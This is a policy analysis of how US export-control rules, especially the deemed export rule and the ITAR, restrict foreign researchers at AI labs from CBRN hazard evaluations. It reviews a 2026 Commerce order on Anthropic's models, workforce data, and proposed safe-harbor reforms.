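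The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule, and it then declined to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews agencies for Congress, later noted that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to Pillsbury. The regulations therefore still contained a control on model weights, with an exemption for a lab's foreign staff, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he did not rely on it.

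BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, as part of its new rule on chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the change removed the control on model weights. It also removed the employee exemption. The rules are now formally looser, but a lab worried about another letter can no longer cite an EAR exemption for its foreign staff.

### Foreign employees at Anthropic and elsewhere

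Under the two letters, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 for 14 days or Fable 5 for 18 days without a license. Little else about the effect on them is public. Anthropic said it removed access for "all users" but did not say whether its American employees kept using the models internally, how many foreign employees the order affected, or whether any safety tests had to stop.

A lab could restrict its own staff more easily than its customers, because it already has to check its employees' right to work. If it also recorded who counted as a U.S. person, as a technology control plan requires, it could let U.S. persons keep working while it applied for licenses for the others. But at BIS's average processing speed in 2025, a license for one employee would have arrived about six weeks after the controls ended.

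The letter also caused concern at other companies because officials had reportedly proposed barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models. Industry opposition kept the proposal out of the June executive order, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. The report does not show how seriously officials considered the proposal or whether President Trump supported it. But ten days after issuing the order, the administration imposed much the same restriction on one company. A separate presidential memorandum that month offered help with vetting staff, which suggests that some officials preferred to check foreign employees individually.

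### Legion's lawsuit

Legion, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft court documents. It built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington, D.C., in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. Anthropic was not a party.

Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that losing the model had caused it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. It also claimed that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement, NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over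 Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asks what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped its claims, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, July 7, 2026). The case therefore produced no decision on whether using a model can be an export. Even a ruling might not have covered foreign staff inside the United States, because Legion's Canadians worked in Canada and their access would have been an ordinary export.

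HSF Kramer concludes that cooperating, as Anthropic did, may be a better model for other companies than litigation. The episode gives only limited support for that advice. Anthropic was negotiating while its customer was suing, so it is hard to know what persuaded Commerce. Anthropic had also shown Fable 5 to the government before releasing it, and that cooperation did not prevent the letter.

### Could it happen again?

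In late June, the government influenced another release without imposing a license requirement. At its request, OpenAI initially limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved organizations. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a process for future releases. The published accounts describe limits on which organizations could use the model, but no separate restriction on their foreign employees.

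Commerce's June 30 decision applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Just Security points out, so another lab could receive a similar letter about a future model. The public might not find out. Anthropic had to explain why a product with hundreds of millions of users had disappeared, but a lab that received a letter about an unreleased model could comply by quietly removing its foreign employees from the project.

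## How many researchers are affected, and what does excluding them cost?

A lab that removed its foreign employees from hazard evaluations would probably lose a small share of its staff, but it could lose specialists who are hard to replace. No reliable figure exists for either loss. Studies of the AI workforce usually classify people by birthplace or education, but the deemed export rule depends on immigration status. Many of these studies also cover only people who publish AI papers, so they may miss a virologist who grades a model's answers.

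### Foreign-born researchers and foreign persons

The usual estimate is that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 report by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. CSET listed the 100 US-based researchers with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines the two. The lists overlapped and contained 217 people in total. Using online profiles and biographies, CSET judged that at least 152 came from abroad or had studied there. Fifty were from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan.

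CSET makes no claims about anyone's legal immigration status. Most of the 152 were over 45 and probably arrived before 2010, so many have had time to become citizens or permanent residents, who are U.S. persons under the export rules. The group may also include Americans who earned a degree abroad. Almost everyone born in the United States is a citizen, so 70% is a rough upper limit on the share of foreign persons among these researchers, and the true share is probably far lower.

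Younger researchers are more likely to be foreign persons because a green card can take years. According to CSET, a Chinese professional who applies in one common category for people with advanced degrees waits about four years. Indians whose applications in that category came up for review in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years. An Indian engineer may therefore remain a foreign person long after a Chinese colleague hired at the same time has become a U.S. person, even though the EAR is more lenient toward Indian citizens.

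### Researchers educated in China

The other standard source is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a former think tank at the Paulson Institute. It used authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as a sample of the world's top-tier researchers, and found that the share with first degrees from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. The 2022 sample had 867 authors and a margin of error of 7%, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

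Those shares are worldwide. Among top-tier researchers at American institutions, 38% are of Chinese origin and 37% are of American origin, according to MacroPolo figures reported in Asia Economy's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. Given the margin of error, the two groups are about the same size. About 63% of these researchers earned their first degree outside the United States.

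MacroPolo calls some people in its sample "foreign nationals", but it recorded only where they studied and worked. It uses the undergraduate degree to assign country of origin, so a researcher who graduated in Beijing and later became an American citizen counts as Chinese. Brookings gives the opposite example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China but took his first degree at Berkeley, so he would count as American. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, call the undergraduate degree "a rough proxy for country of origin".

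Some newer figures attributed to MacroPolo are doubtful, and one of them, that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions, is best ignored. Just Security credits it to MacroPolo, and it also appears in "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, although MacroPolo had announced that it was closing and would publish nothing more on its site. Version 3.0 also conflicts with the original research. It puts the share of China-educated researchers who were working in China in 2019 at 16%, while Sheehan, who helped write the original study, and Zhuang put it at 37%.

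### Figures closer to the legal definition

A better estimate would count people by immigration status. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) comes close, reporting that most full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Apart from any refugees and people with asylum, those students are foreign persons. But they are the labs' future recruiting pool, not their current staff.

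The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that people on H-1B visas make up 4.3% of the American AI workforce. The estimate leaves out people on other visas, such as the O-1, and covers a much wider range of jobs than research at a leading lab.

Figures for individual companies are scarce. Anthropic had 219 H-1B workers approved between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites the company's Securities and Exchange Commission filing, which lists about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If all 219 still worked there on H-1B visas, they would be about 4% of the staff. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* notes that the approvals do not show how many H-1B workers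 the company has today. Some may have left or received green cards, and Anthropic may employ many people on other visas.

The number of affected researchers is probably growing. Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic's certified H-1B applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's from 20 to 63.

| Group | Reported share | Why it differs from the share of foreign persons |
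|---|---|---|
| 217 leading AI researchers in the United States (CSET) | 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated | Includes citizens and permanent residents |
| Top-tier researchers at American institutions in 2022 (MacroPolo) | About 63% with a first degree from abroad | Records education, not immigration status |
| The American AI workforce (Economic Innovation Group) | 4.3% on H-1B visas | Leaves out other visas |
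| Anthropic's staff (Rahman and thezvi) | Up to about 4% on H-1B visas | Leaves out other visas, and counts past approvals |

The first two rows cover elite researchers and the last two cover whole workforces, so averaging them would be meaningless. The rows show how much the answer depends on which group is counted.

### Who the evaluators are

None of these figures describes hazard evaluators. Bloomfield and colleagues write, without giving numbers, that many of the world's top biosecurity experts are foreign nationals from places such as Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and that the small group of people who run these tests "frequently includes foreign nationals".

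If foreign biosecurity experts come mostly from Australia Group countries, their main obstacle would be the ITAR. Statistics on AI researchers, whose most common foreign origins are China and India, would then be a poor guide to which rules affect evaluators. An evaluation team also needs engineers who can get the best performance out of a model. These engineers are more likely than the biosecurity experts to be Chinese citizens, who face stricter limits on biological material under both the EAR and the ITAR. A lab could therefore have more trouble including its engineers than its biologists.

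Bloomfield and colleagues cite a paper in *Science* that is an example of what international teams can do. Companies that sell custom-made genetic material screen orders for dangerous sequences. Experts at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom exposed weaknesses that AI had created in this screening and helped to patch them. Hazard evaluators also try to find dangers before someone exploits them.

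The paper is weaker evidence about what happens inside a lab. Bloomfield and colleagues don't report whether any of its authors needed an export license, and researchers who intend to publish have more freedom under the EAR than a lab that keeps its transcripts confidential.

The UK government's AI Security Institute helped Anthropic test Claude Fable 5's safeguards in 2026. The deemed export rule already existed then, so it has not stopped American labs from working with foreign testers.

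But the institute is in an easier legal position than a foreign employee, whom License Exception GOV does not cover. Its work is also weak evidence about Chinese or Indian evaluators in San Francisco, who are subject to different rules.

### Evidence that the rules keep people out

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the rules leave labs with only bad options, because competition pushes them to finish an evaluation within weeks and a license can take a month or more. A lab can delay its release, test with Americans only and accept a worse evaluation, or include foreign colleagues and risk a violation. They add that some labs might respond by testing less.

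This account of the incentives is plausible, but it does not name a lab that has taken any of these courses. The choice is also less stark for a permanent team, which can get multi-year licenses before a test begins.

The best support from inside the industry is OpenAI's complaint to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI would benefit from lighter regulation, so its complaint calls for caution, but it also runs these tests and knows what its lawyers have told its staff. In Bloomfield and colleagues' account of the complaint, OpenAI does not identify any test it delayed or person it excluded.

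The clearest documented exclusion is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). But that order was an emergency letter to one company, so it is not evidence of how the ordinary deemed export rule affects evaluation teams.

Neither Bloomfield and colleagues nor Just Security reports how many evaluators have been unable to get a license, how many tests labs have dropped or narrowed, or how many employees labs have kept off a team. Those numbers would help in judging the effect of the ordinary rule. BIS's published denial rates don't help much because they also cover shipments of goods.

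Labs' own documents could provide more direct evidence. A job posting for a biological evaluator might require a U.S. person, and a system card, the report a lab publishes about a new model, might mention that only U.S. persons read the transcripts. Neither article cites such a posting or system card. Even such a posting would be ambiguous, since a company might require a U.S. person out of caution when the law would let it hire a Canadian.

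### Few jobs, scarce specialists

Khawam and Schnabel, two of Bloomfield's co-authors, give a less alarming account in their July 2026 article for Just Security. They write that most employees at an AI lab will never need controlled information, and that a lab with a good technology control plan can confine the cost of licensing to "a small set of roles".

The two articles are compatible, because a job can be rare within a company and still be hard to fill. Suppose a company of 5,300 people has a biology evaluation team of six, two of whom are foreign persons. Excluding them would affect about 0.04% of the company's staff and a third of the team. If they were also the team's only virologists, nobody left on the team could reliably grade virology answers.

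Excluding a researcher matters less if the company can find a substitute. An American virologist or an outside testing firm might do the work just as well. In a narrow specialty there may be far fewer candidates, since a good evaluator needs to know both the science and how to question a model. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an incomplete evaluation could lead a company to release a model without noticing its dangerous abilities. This is the most serious harm they describe and the hardest to observe, because a team seldom learns what a missing colleague would have caught.

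Khawam and Schnabel also worry that strict limits would drive researchers abroad. The available evidence suggests that established researchers do not leave easily. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. The 87 had stayed through long visa delays, a series of failed prosecutions of Chinese scientists and the pandemic travel bans, all of which seem more serious grievances than being left out of a few weapons tests.

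Losing even a few people can matter, though. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who studied at Carnegie Mellon University and went home to found Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models that many American startups now use. Sheehan and Zhuang do not mention export licensing among the pressures on researchers to leave.

Sheehan and Zhuang are more concerned about researchers who never come to the United States, and they see signs that more Chinese researchers are choosing to stay in China. MacroPolo found that 42% of top-tier researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Export rules could discourage some researchers from coming if they expect American employers to shut them out of important work. A study of researchers who have already moved to the United States cannot detect that effect.

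## What changes to the rules have been proposed?

OpenAI and three lawyers who study biosecurity have separately asked the government to let foreign specialists join hazard evaluations without individual licenses. The lawyers would limit this permission to people from low-risk countries and require screening, records and audits. OpenAI's only stated condition was that the staff be "vetted". BIS gave a similar permission for quantum computing in 2024, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have done so for AI evaluations.

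### OpenAI's request

In September 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. OpenAI replied on October 27 with an 11-page letter from Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Most of the letter concerns electricity, manufacturing and job training, but one bullet point contains a request about export controls.

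Lehane (2025) asked BIS and DDTC either to issue a general authorization covering the exports and deemed exports involved in AI safety work on CBRN "and other sensitive domains", or to state that companies don't need one. The stated aim was to let American companies test with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy licensing process.

A general authorization would work like a license exception, so any company that met its conditions could use it without applying. A confirmation that no authorization is needed would be a legal interpretation. BIS could plausibly issue one for a foreign evaluator's own conversations with a model, but not for an American showing him a controlled transcript, because the regulation plainly covers that.

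The request also covers ordinary exports, so a company could send transcripts to a testing firm abroad. It names no countries, so it would treat Chinese and Canadian colleagues alike, and it does not specify who would vet them or by what standard. It would not be enough for nuclear tests, because BIS and DDTC cannot authorize access to Restricted Data or to technology that the Energy Department controls under Part 810.

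In the same letter, Lehane made a more specific request about child safety. He asked the Justice Department for immunity for companies that test their models "under strict containment", using protocols first cleared by the department's child exploitation section or a similarly reputable organization. He proposed no such safeguards for weapons testing, but that request was a single bullet point, and OpenAI may have expected the agencies to add conditions.

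### Guidance first, then a safe harbor

Five weeks later, Bloomfield and colleagues published a more detailed proposal in two steps. BIS and DDTC would start by issuing guidance on biosecurity evaluations. In it they would:

- confirm that genuine evaluations serve national security
- explain which licenses suit them, including licenses that last several years
- set up faster reviews with guaranteed response times
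- confirm that testing a model does not count as helping a weapons program under the EAR's rule on U.S. persons

The government would give up little by adopting the last item, because it would only settle a doubt about work that nobody seems to want to forbid. The guarantee of a response time is harder to judge because the proposal doesn't give a number of days or say what happens if an agency misses the deadline. BIS already misses Congress's nonbinding 30-day goal, so a new deadline would change little unless late applications counted as approved. The agencies would probably resist that for weapons information.

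The agencies would then create a license exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. "Approved organizations" could use them to test models, and to fix their safeguards, with foreign specialists. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the conditions might include:

- a list of low-risk countries whose nationals qualify
- biosecurity procedures and staff screening at the organization
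- records of each evaluation, kept for the government to review
- periodic audits

They also want the agencies to address chemical, radiological and nuclear tests at the same time as biological ones, because labs usually run them together.

The ITAR exemption would make much more difference than the EAR exception, because it would let the Canadian read documents for which he now needs DDTC's authorization. For Canadian and British evaluators, the EAR exception would mainly help with the two toxins that BIS controls for every country. It could also help colleagues from friendly countries outside the Australia Group, such as Singapore.

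The Chinese biologist would gain nothing from either change, because no agency is likely to put China on a low-risk list. The British evaluator who used to be an Iranian citizen would be a difficult case, because DDTC would have to decide whether to treat her as British or, as it traditionally has under the ITAR, as Iranian too.

Two of the three lawyers, Khawam and Schnabel, later made a broader proposal in a July 2026 article for Just Security. They ask the government to publish a framework for vetting foreign employees, so that labs need not infer the rules from letters to individual companies. Decisions would depend on each person's contacts and conduct wherever the law allows. They also suggest that Congress override California's background-check procedures, but only for defined sensitive jobs at AI companies.

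An earlier Just Security article from the Law Reform Institute proposes that the government consider what foreign models can do. The EAR already lets BIS relax a control when a comparable item is available abroad. If anyone can get the same answer from a Chinese model, keeping an American model's transcript from a Canadian protects little. But BIS makes these decisions item by item, so to apply the idea to a pathogen, officials would have to check that the foreign model's answer was correct and equally useful.

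### BIS's general license of 2024

The precedent is a September 6 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024), which put new controls on quantum computers, advanced chips and metal 3D printers, and on the technology for making them. For most of this technology, the deemed export requirement covered only people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency was in certain countries of concern, including China. BIS then issued a general license, a standing permission in the regulations, that let many of those people keep working.

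**Quantum computing.** The license covers the listed quantum technology and software, including for people a company hires later. BIS said that the United States would keep relying on foreign talent, that qualified people were scarce worldwide, and that temporary residents earned more than half of American degrees in the field. It concluded that requiring individual licenses would be "devastating" to progress.

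For one new transistor design used in advanced chips, the license covers only foreign employees and contractors who were already working on September 6, 2024. They may also see later versions of the technology. BIS reasoned that chip companies already protect this information closely because it is commercially valuable.

BIS gave no general license for metal 3D printing because it lacked "comparable information" about the industry. Staff who already had access could keep it, but a new hire from a country of concern needs an individual license.

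The license does not cover prohibited end uses or anyone on the government's lists of restricted parties, such as the Entity List. The employer must also keep records and report to BIS. For quantum work, eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports* requires the employer to describe the technology it released by February 1 each year and to give the same details about each person that a license application would require. If someone with access leaves, the employer must tell BIS within 30 days and say, if it knows, whether the person is going to work in a country of concern. BIS can require an individual license for anyone if it has concerns about their access, and a false or missing report violates the EAR.

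When BIS issued the rule, it also asked whether it should withdraw the quantum license, how many people would then need individual licenses, and whether companies would move their research elsewhere. *Commerce Control List*, a letter from the quantum industry group QED-C, responds to the question about withdrawal. The reporting duties were still in the regulations on June 11, 2026, so the license appears to have remained in effect for at least 21 months.

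| | OpenAI's request | Bloomfield and colleagues' safe harbor | BIS's quantum license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access it covers | "Vetted personnel" | People from listed low-risk countries | People from countries of concern |
| Subject | CBRN "and other sensitive domains" | Biological evaluations, with similar treatment for other CBRN tests | Listed quantum technology and software |
| What the government receives | Not stated | Records on request, and audits | A yearly report on each person, and notice of departures |

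### What evaluators could borrow from it

The 2024 rule took effect the day it was published, without prior public comment, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual procedure. BIS could issue a general license for evaluations in the same way. It could also copy the 2024 rule's checks against restricted-party lists, its departure notices and its provision letting BIS end one person's access without ending everyone's. Employers would still have to collect passports and resumes, but their staff could start work without waiting for a licensing decision.

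BIS gave its broadest permission to the quantum computing industry, whose dependence on foreign staff it could describe, and none to the 3D printing industry, which it knew little about. AI labs have not published how many of their evaluators are foreign persons or how many tests they have narrowed, so they look more like the 3D printing industry.

Other parts of the license would not work for evaluation teams. Quantum companies know which technology they are releasing and can describe it in a report, but an evaluation team learns what a transcript contains only after the model has written it. An AI lab also lacks the commercial reason a chip company has to guard its designs, because an unpublished method for producing a pathogen has no commercial value to the lab. The lab would guard the method to protect its reputation and avoid penalties.

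BIS was also softening controls it had created that same day, whereas evaluators want an exception to long-standing weapons controls, many of which the United States coordinates with the rest of the Australia Group. Even with that exception, the Canadian would need DDTC's permission for ITAR documents, which cause him the most trouble.

### The security case against loosening

Opponents of a safe harbor can point out that it would cover some of the most dangerous information these rules control. A leaked quantum design may help a rival catch up, but a leaked working method for making a weapon could lead to deaths, and the leak could not be undone.

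A list of low-risk countries answers this objection fairly well under the EAR, because BIS already trusts nationals of those countries with most of the biological material. The objection is much stronger under the ITAR. The State Department excluded information on biological agents from its exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, two of the closest U.S. allies, and reformers want to exempt that information for nationals of even more countries.

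They could reply that the exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom lets data go to hundreds of companies overseas. A rule for evaluations could forbid copies and require people to read the material in a secured room at an American lab. Bloomfield and colleagues do not propose these limits, but adding them would make their proposed ITAR exemption easier to defend.

Foreign intelligence services also recruit people inside American companies, and a list of countries does little to prevent that. A spy can be a British citizen, and the OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accused in September 2026 was a permanent resident, so the deemed export rule would not have stopped them. Just Security notes that Beijing's recruitment programs have pursued leading researchers with no ties to China. Recruiting scientists openly is not espionage, but it shows that nationality is a poor guide to where someone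 will work next.

Staff screening addresses this risk more directly. However, BIS and other departments now examine a person's history before he sees anything, and staff screening would replace their check with one by his employer. Labs have less information than the government, and they want the test finished.

Yearly reports would not make up for the lost review. Under the quantum license's timetable, BIS might not learn about someone who started in January until February of the following year, long after a three-week evaluation had ended. A better condition would require the lab to send the names before the test and give the agencies a few days to object. A permanent team would need to do this only once for each person, so it would rarely delay a test.

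The government would also have to decide which tests are genuine. Bloomfield and colleagues want to protect "bona fide" evaluations but do not define the term, and a lab's own description is weak evidence. Audits and stored transcripts would let officials check afterwards what a team had asked and who had read the answers, but not why someone asked a question. The transcripts would also be a target for theft.

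The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security answered the same White House request as OpenAI. Its *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025) proposes that the Commerce Department's AI testing center write standards for biosecurity evaluations. A federal laboratory program would accredit outside evaluators to certify that companies meet those standards. The proposal is meant to protect companies from lawsuits and does not mention export rules, but BIS and DDTC could use the same accreditation to decide which organizations to approve.

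Hopkins and her colleagues warn that companies would shop for the most lenient certifier if private bodies set their own requirements, so they want a single federal standard. The testing center had issued no such standard when they wrote, and its budget is small. Accreditation would also show only that a firm is competent to run tests, not that each test is genuine. The best safeguard against a sham test is probably to have an outside body approve the protocol before anyone runs it, as OpenAI offered for child safety.

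### Why reformers want to keep some liability

Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep some export liability for AI companies. They argue that if a company may be liable for what its public model tells foreign users, it has a reason to find out what the model can do before releasing it. They want the agencies to make it easier for companies to test their models while "striving to sharpen firms' interest in doing so".

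This incentive is weaker than it sounds, because there appears to be no public report of a penalty over a model's output. Testing can even increase a company's legal risk. Only willful violations are crimes, so a company that reads a transcript full of controlled information and then releases the model unchanged is in a worse position than one that did not test it.

A safe harbor could preserve the incentive by covering only the test and the repair of safeguards, leaving the company liable for the released model's outputs to the public. The proposal from Bloomfield and colleagues fits this limit. OpenAI's wording is looser, because "AI safety work" could include a trial release to thousands of users that a company describes as a safety exercise.

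### What the government had done by December 2026

BIS's main AI rule of late 2026 concerns chips, and its November 15 press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention evaluations. According to the release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. If BIS's AI policy now depends on the White House, evaluators may need to persuade officials there first. The rule took effect on November 19, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS will take comments until January 19, 2027. A lab could raise the problem of evaluations in a comment, but BIS would not have to address it in a rule about data centers.

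Commerce came closest to a general permission for foreign staff on June 26, 2026, when it issued a short-lived exemption that covered named partners and a single model.

The situation at the State Department is less clear. In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel were still asking the government to publish a framework. ExecutiveGov's headline about the department's October overhaul of the ITAR mentions a general license and faster reviews. Either could help evaluators, depending on which data and people the new text covers, so a lab should read it before assuming that the Canadian still needs a DSP-5.

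In Congress, the bill to raise EAR penalties and the Remote Access Security Act would both tighten the rules. Neither had become law by the latest reports, which date from September 2026 for the first and November 2026 for the second. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
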